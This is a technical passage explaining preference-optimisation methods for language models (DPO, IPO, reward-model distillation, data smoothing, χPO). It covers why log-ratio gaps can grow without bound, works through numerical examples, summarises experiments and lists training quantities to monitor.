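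Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that if each response in a dataset appears in only one pair and has its own parameter, every optimum of the DPO loss has an infinite log-ratio gap on every pair, for every positive $\beta$. They consider these conditions close to practice because most pairs have only one or a few labels and policies have billions of parameters.

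### Why RLHF suffers less

The best-fitting reward gaps are infinite in RLHF too, but Azar and colleagues point out that real reward models don't reach them. Developers regularise the reward model and train it briefly, so its gaps stay finite and the KL penalty works as intended in the second stage. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

This explanation assumes that developers limit the reward model more strictly than they would limit DPO. If reward model training stops at a reward gap of 2.2, the optimal RLHF policy at $\beta = 0.1$ has $h = 22$, the same as a DPO run stopped when $\beta h = 2.2$. The advantage of RLHF is that developers can use held-out loss to decide when to stop training the reward model, and then adjust $\beta$ separately.

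Azar and colleagues also prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even if preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry, provided that a finite reward fit exists. No finite fit exists when a flexible model can separate the labels. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, argue more broadly that the constraints developers inevitably add during training can undo the equivalence.

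### Identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues replace the log-odds with the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that produces the responses people compare, and let $w(y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats a random response from $\mu$. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[w(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

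This is the RLHF objective with $w$ as the reward, so the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}$, and

$$h = \frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\beta}.$$

Both win rates lie between 0 and 1, so $h$ can never exceed $1/\beta$.

The developer doesn't know $w$, but a single label can stand in for the difference in win rates. Let $I$ be 1 if the label favours $y$ and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues prove that minimising the average of $(h - I/\beta)^2$ gives the same policy, if the two responses are independent draws from $\mu$ and $\mu$ covers the same responses as the reference policy. Each label counts once in each direction, with $I = 1$ for the chosen response and $I = 0$ after swapping the two:

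$$\tfrac12\left[\left(h-\tfrac1\beta\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

The last term is a constant, which leaves the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

For the sky prompt, suppose the reference probability is 0.2 for the plain explanation and 0.8 for the other response, with one label preferring the plain explanation and $\beta = 0.1$. IPO raises $h$ to 5 and pulls it back if it goes higher. At $h = 5$, the odds of the plain explanation have risen by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, from 0.25 to 37, so its probability is 0.97. DPO keeps pushing $h$ upwards past 5, even at 22, where the model's predicted preference is 90%, and at 46, where it is 99%.

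IPO stops at the same point as cDPO with an assumed flip rate of 0.38, because $\sigma(\beta h) = \sigma(0.5) = 0.62$ at that point for every $\beta$. The two losses differ on pairs with many labels. If $h$ can vary freely on a pair and a share $p$ of its labels favours $y$, the IPO loss is lowest at $h = (2p-1)/(2\beta)$.

| Share of labels for y | h under DPO, β = 0.1 | h under IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
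| 0.6 | 4.1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 1 | no limit | 5 |

IPO is also easy to correct for random label flips. A flip rate of $\eta$ multiplies every target by $1-2\eta$ on average, which is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $1-2\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$ the average target falls from 5 to 4, and the developer can restore it by lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.08.

### What the bounded target loses

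A bounded target loses information about preference strength. With one label per pair, IPO has the same target $h$ for a spelling correction as for a dangerous medical error. Repeated labels help little on clear pairs, because the target rises only from 4 to 5 as agreement goes from 90% to 100%.

The fixed target can also make consistent labels pull the gaps in different directions. If A is labelled better than B, and B better than C, IPO with $\beta = 0.1$ sets both gaps to 5, which puts A ahead of C by 10. Adding a label for A over C reduces that lead to 6.7, even though it agrees with the other two labels, because IPO also sets a target of 5 for the A–C gap and the best compromise is 3.3 for each adjacent gap. Fisch and colleagues prove this for chains of any length. The lead of 6.7 is the correct optimum of IPO's objective, and the estimate of 10 was too large because nobody had compared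 A with C. IPO is therefore sensitive to which pairs a dataset omits.

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four responses and no prompts. In the first, they trained on one label each for A over B, B over C and A over C, for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. DPO learned to always choose A at every $\beta$, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as $\beta$ grew. From a uniform reference policy at $\beta = 1$, the IPO optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

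The other two experiments are less clear. In the second, one response never won, and DPO reduced its probability to zero at every $\beta$. But the printed dataset omits that response from every comparison, which would give DPO no training signal to lower its probability, so the dataset is probably misprinted. In the third, IPO chose a response that beat each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO chose one that beat a single rival 99% of the time and lost 75% of its other comparisons. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% result. But if all pairs are compared equally often, DPO's optimum also ranks responses by total win rate, and the first response leads by 2.25 to 1.49. The difference must therefore come from sampling or training, not from the DPO loss itself.

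### Stopping early and limiting the rewards

Early stopping works because the rewards of frequently compared responses change first. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step from equal rewards, each response's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In their example, one pair is compared 1,000 times and another pair only once. Suppose the best response wins 731 of the 1,000 comparisons and loses the single one. Its wins minus losses are 461, compared with 1 for the response that beat it once. With unlimited training, the reward of the response that won the single comparison would rise infinitely far above that of the best response.

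Early stopping makes $\beta$ harder to interpret, though. If $h$ varies freely and no label opposes it, small-step gradient descent on the DPO loss increases $h$ at the rate $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. After a training time of 1,000:

| KL coefficient β | h at the stopping time | h with unlimited training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 21.8 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | infinite |

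The weakest penalty moves the policy least here because it also makes the gradient small. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so real runs can behave differently. In *C2-DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and found that larger values of $\beta$ kept it closer to the reference policy. In a run of ordinary length, $\beta$ still has an effect, but the effect depends on when training stops.

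A limit on reward size gives a stopping point that doesn't depend on time. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$ to the loss on an unopposed label stops the gap where

$$\sigma(-\Delta) = \lambda\Delta.$$

Iterative data smoothing, the method of Zhu and colleagues, limits the gap by changing the labels instead. After each pass over the data, it replaces each label with a weighted average of its current value and the model's prediction. Let $s$ be a label that starts at 1. With small steps, $\Delta$ changes at the rate $a\,(s-\sigma(\Delta))$ and $s$ at the rate $b\,(\sigma(\Delta)-s)$, where $a$ is proportional to the number of labels on the pair. These rates keep $\Delta/a + s/b$ at its starting value, $1/b$. Movement stops when $s = \sigma(\Delta)$, so

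$$\sigma(-\Delta) = \frac{b}{a}\,\Delta.$$

This is the equation for the squared penalty with $\lambda = b/a$. If $b/a = 1$ for a pair labelled once, the gaps are:

| Unanimous labels on the pair | b/a | Final gap | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 5.24 | 0.995 |

A larger number of unanimous labels therefore justifies a larger gap, which is sensible when the true preference is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues state that the only stationary point is a gap of zero, but in their equations this is true only when some labels on the pair conflict.

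The experiments used Anthropic's dialogue data, with labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model based on a 6-billion-parameter reward model. The reward models trained on these labels had 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. On each pass, smoothing moved a label 70% of the way to the prediction of the reward model being trained, so after two passes a recorded label kept only 9% of its weight. With ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one or two passes, while with smoothing it kept falling. Each method's best checkpoint then served as the reward model for training a policy with PPO. With the ordinary reward model, the true reward started to decline within a few thousand steps, while with smoothing it continued to rise. Because both methods used their best checkpoint, early stopping alone does not explain the difference.

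### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues bring back the reward model without reinforcement learning. They first fit a reward model to the labels and then train the policy to match its gaps $\hat\Delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\Delta - \beta h)^2\big].$$

The loss is lowest at $h = \hat\Delta/\beta$, which is finite whenever the reward gap is finite. Unlike IPO, distillation can set a different target for each pair. The second stage needs no labels, so it can also use pairs that nobody has compared. Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as a special case in which the chosen response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. That would give a target of $1/\beta$, so matching IPO's usual target of $1/(2\beta)$ requires a reward gap of one half on every pair.

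Distillation moves the problem to the reward model, whose reward gaps can also grow without limit on separable data. Even a finite gap of 50 gives $h = 500$ at $\beta = 0.1$. The developer still has to stop training the reward model early or regularise it.

Their main experiment used deterministic labels from an "oracle" reward model, which relabelled pairs of Reddit summaries and later scored the trained policies. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs where the lengths clearly differed. The researchers selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, so that in some sets the shorter summary usually won, contrary to the oracle's overall preference.

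When the longer summary won at most half the time, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO. The best version trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases and let the policy match whichever one it fitted most closely. It also penalised $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which becomes very large if the policy nearly stops producing something the reference policy often produces. DPO with that penalty but without distillation did no better than the distilled versions. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best.

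The benefit was small on data without an artificial bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the five-model version won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. Distillation from one reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

A finite log-ratio gap does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes more likely. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying both responses' probabilities by the same factor leaves $h$ unchanged. They apply this objection to IPO as well as DPO. For example, suppose the reference policy gives each response in a pair a probability of 0.2. Both of these policies reach IPO's target of 5:

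| Policy | Preferred response | Rejected response | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| First trained policy | 0.4 | 0.0027 | 0.597 |
| Second trained policy | 0.004 | 0.000027 | 0.996 |

The second policy has almost abandoned both responses, and the loss on this pair is the same.

Fisch and colleagues show how training can lead there, using a model that draws each word independently. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "sky", "is", "blue" and "green", all equally likely at first. The chosen response is "the sky is blue" and the rejected one is "the sky is green". The shared words cancel in the loss, so training raises the score of "blue" and lowers that of "green" by the same amount.

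| h | "the sky is blue" | "the sky is green" | "blue blue blue blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.00027 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.00022 | 0.0000015 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.000005 | 0.000000002 | 0.81 |

The chosen sentence's probability rises slightly at first and then collapses, because "blue" takes probability away from the sentence's other words. Even at IPO's target of 5, the sentence is one-seventh as likely as before training. A real language model takes word order into account, so it can avoid this failure, but the example explains why pairs of similar responses are risky. Fisch and colleagues note that early stopping is a compromise between pairs like these and pairs that still need training.

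Asadi and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They replace the KL penalty in RLHF with a sum over only the responses in the dataset, and show that the new objective leads to the same DPO loss. For a response in the dataset with reward $r$, its optimum satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r - r_{\text{out}}}{\beta} - 1,$$

where $r_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward of any response outside the dataset. If some outside response is at least as good, the policy gives $y$ at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its original probability, even if labellers preferred it. Subtracting this equation for two responses cancels $r_{\text{out}}$ and the $-1$, so neither appears in the DPO loss. But the same loss also follows from the original RLHF objective, which has no such optimum. The result therefore shows that DPO permits both probabilities to fall, not that it requires it.

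Asadi and colleagues find that IPO and cDPO share the weakness. Their method, C2-DPO, adds a limit on how much probability can move between the two responses. It beat DPO on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

A bounded target also worsens a problem raised by Yang and colleagues: a policy can achieve a low loss while still favouring the rejected response. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected response a log-probability 8 higher than the preferred one, as can easily happen with long texts. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO raises $h$ to 5 and stops, leaving the rejected response $e^3 \approx 20$ times more likely. If the pair's labels never conflict, DPO would eventually reverse the order, although its gradient weakens as $h$ grows.

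Collecting new comparisons during training can reveal when the policy has shifted probability to responses outside the dataset. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) describes online IPO, in which the current policy generates both responses in each new pair and a trained preference model labels them. If the policy often generated "blue blue blue blue", that response would soon appear in a comparison, and it would lose as long as the preference model judged such unusual text correctly.

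### Chi-squared regularisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a stronger penalty to the KL divergence. With $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the chi-squared divergence is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big].$$

The chi-squared divergence increases far more than the KL divergence when a rare response becomes common. Raising a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 contributes about 3.1 to the KL divergence and 125 to the chi-squared divergence.

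The resulting method, χPO, replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z + \log z$. It also clips the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards at twice the maximum reward, so the loss stops pushing an unopposed pair apart once the difference reaches that limit. If the maximum reward is 1, $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected response's probability stays the same, χPO reaches the limit when the preferred response is about 18 times as likely as it was at the start. With $\log z$, the same limit would allow a factor of 485 million.

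The extra $z$ also partly addresses Jiang and colleagues' objection. The difference in $z+\log z$ is 7.0 for the first trained policy in the earlier table and 5.0 for the second, so χPO's loss is lower for the one that keeps the preferred response likely. This advantage disappears once both probabilities are very small, because $z$ is then negligible.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses. The reference policy usually gives a safe response worth 0.5 or a useless one worth 0, and it gives each of two rare responses with probability 0.05. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0. If neither appears in the labelled data, the labels don't distinguish them, and the fitted reward may rank the worthless one higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy trained with DPO would then give the worthless rare response 94% of the time and the safe one 6%. With chi-squared regularisation,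 it would give them 26% and 72% of the time. Under DPO, the safe and useless responses, which are the two in the dataset, both become less likely than they were before training.

They also trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds.

| KL coefficient β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
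|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error when each method uses its best setting. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates long training and a badly chosen $\beta$. Comparing the methods at equal $\beta$ somewhat favors χPO, because its total penalty is stronger, but DPO also deteriorated with longer training at the standard $\beta$ of 0.05.

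### Signs of runaway training

The training loss is a poor guide, because it keeps falling while the policy gets worse. A developer should record these quantities throughout the run:

- **The log-ratio gap.** If accuracy on the training labels is near 100% and the average $h$ is still rising, nothing in the data is limiting it. At $\beta = 0.1$, an $h$ above 46 means the model predicts more than 99% agreement, perhaps from a single label. Under IPO, $h$ should level off at or below about $1/(2\beta)$.
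- **The probability of the preferred response.** Asadi and colleagues track the sum of the two log-ratios, which fell sharply in their DPO runs. It is better to plot the two separately, because a falling sum is harmless if only the rejected response is becoming less likely.
- **The distance from the reference policy.** The developer has to measure this on new responses from the current policy, since the training pairs cannot show where the missing probability has gone. Asadi and colleagues generated 32 responses per test prompt and averaged $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
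- **Quality at intermediate checkpoints.** In the summarisation experiment, DPO's win rate peaked after about half a pass and then declined. Reading some of the outputs may also reveal repeated words or phrases that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones.
- **The effect of changing β.** At a finite DPO optimum, doubling $\beta$ halves $h$. If two otherwise identical runs don't show roughly that change, or if $h$ depends mainly on the number of steps, the stopping time is controlling the policy and the KL coefficient is not.
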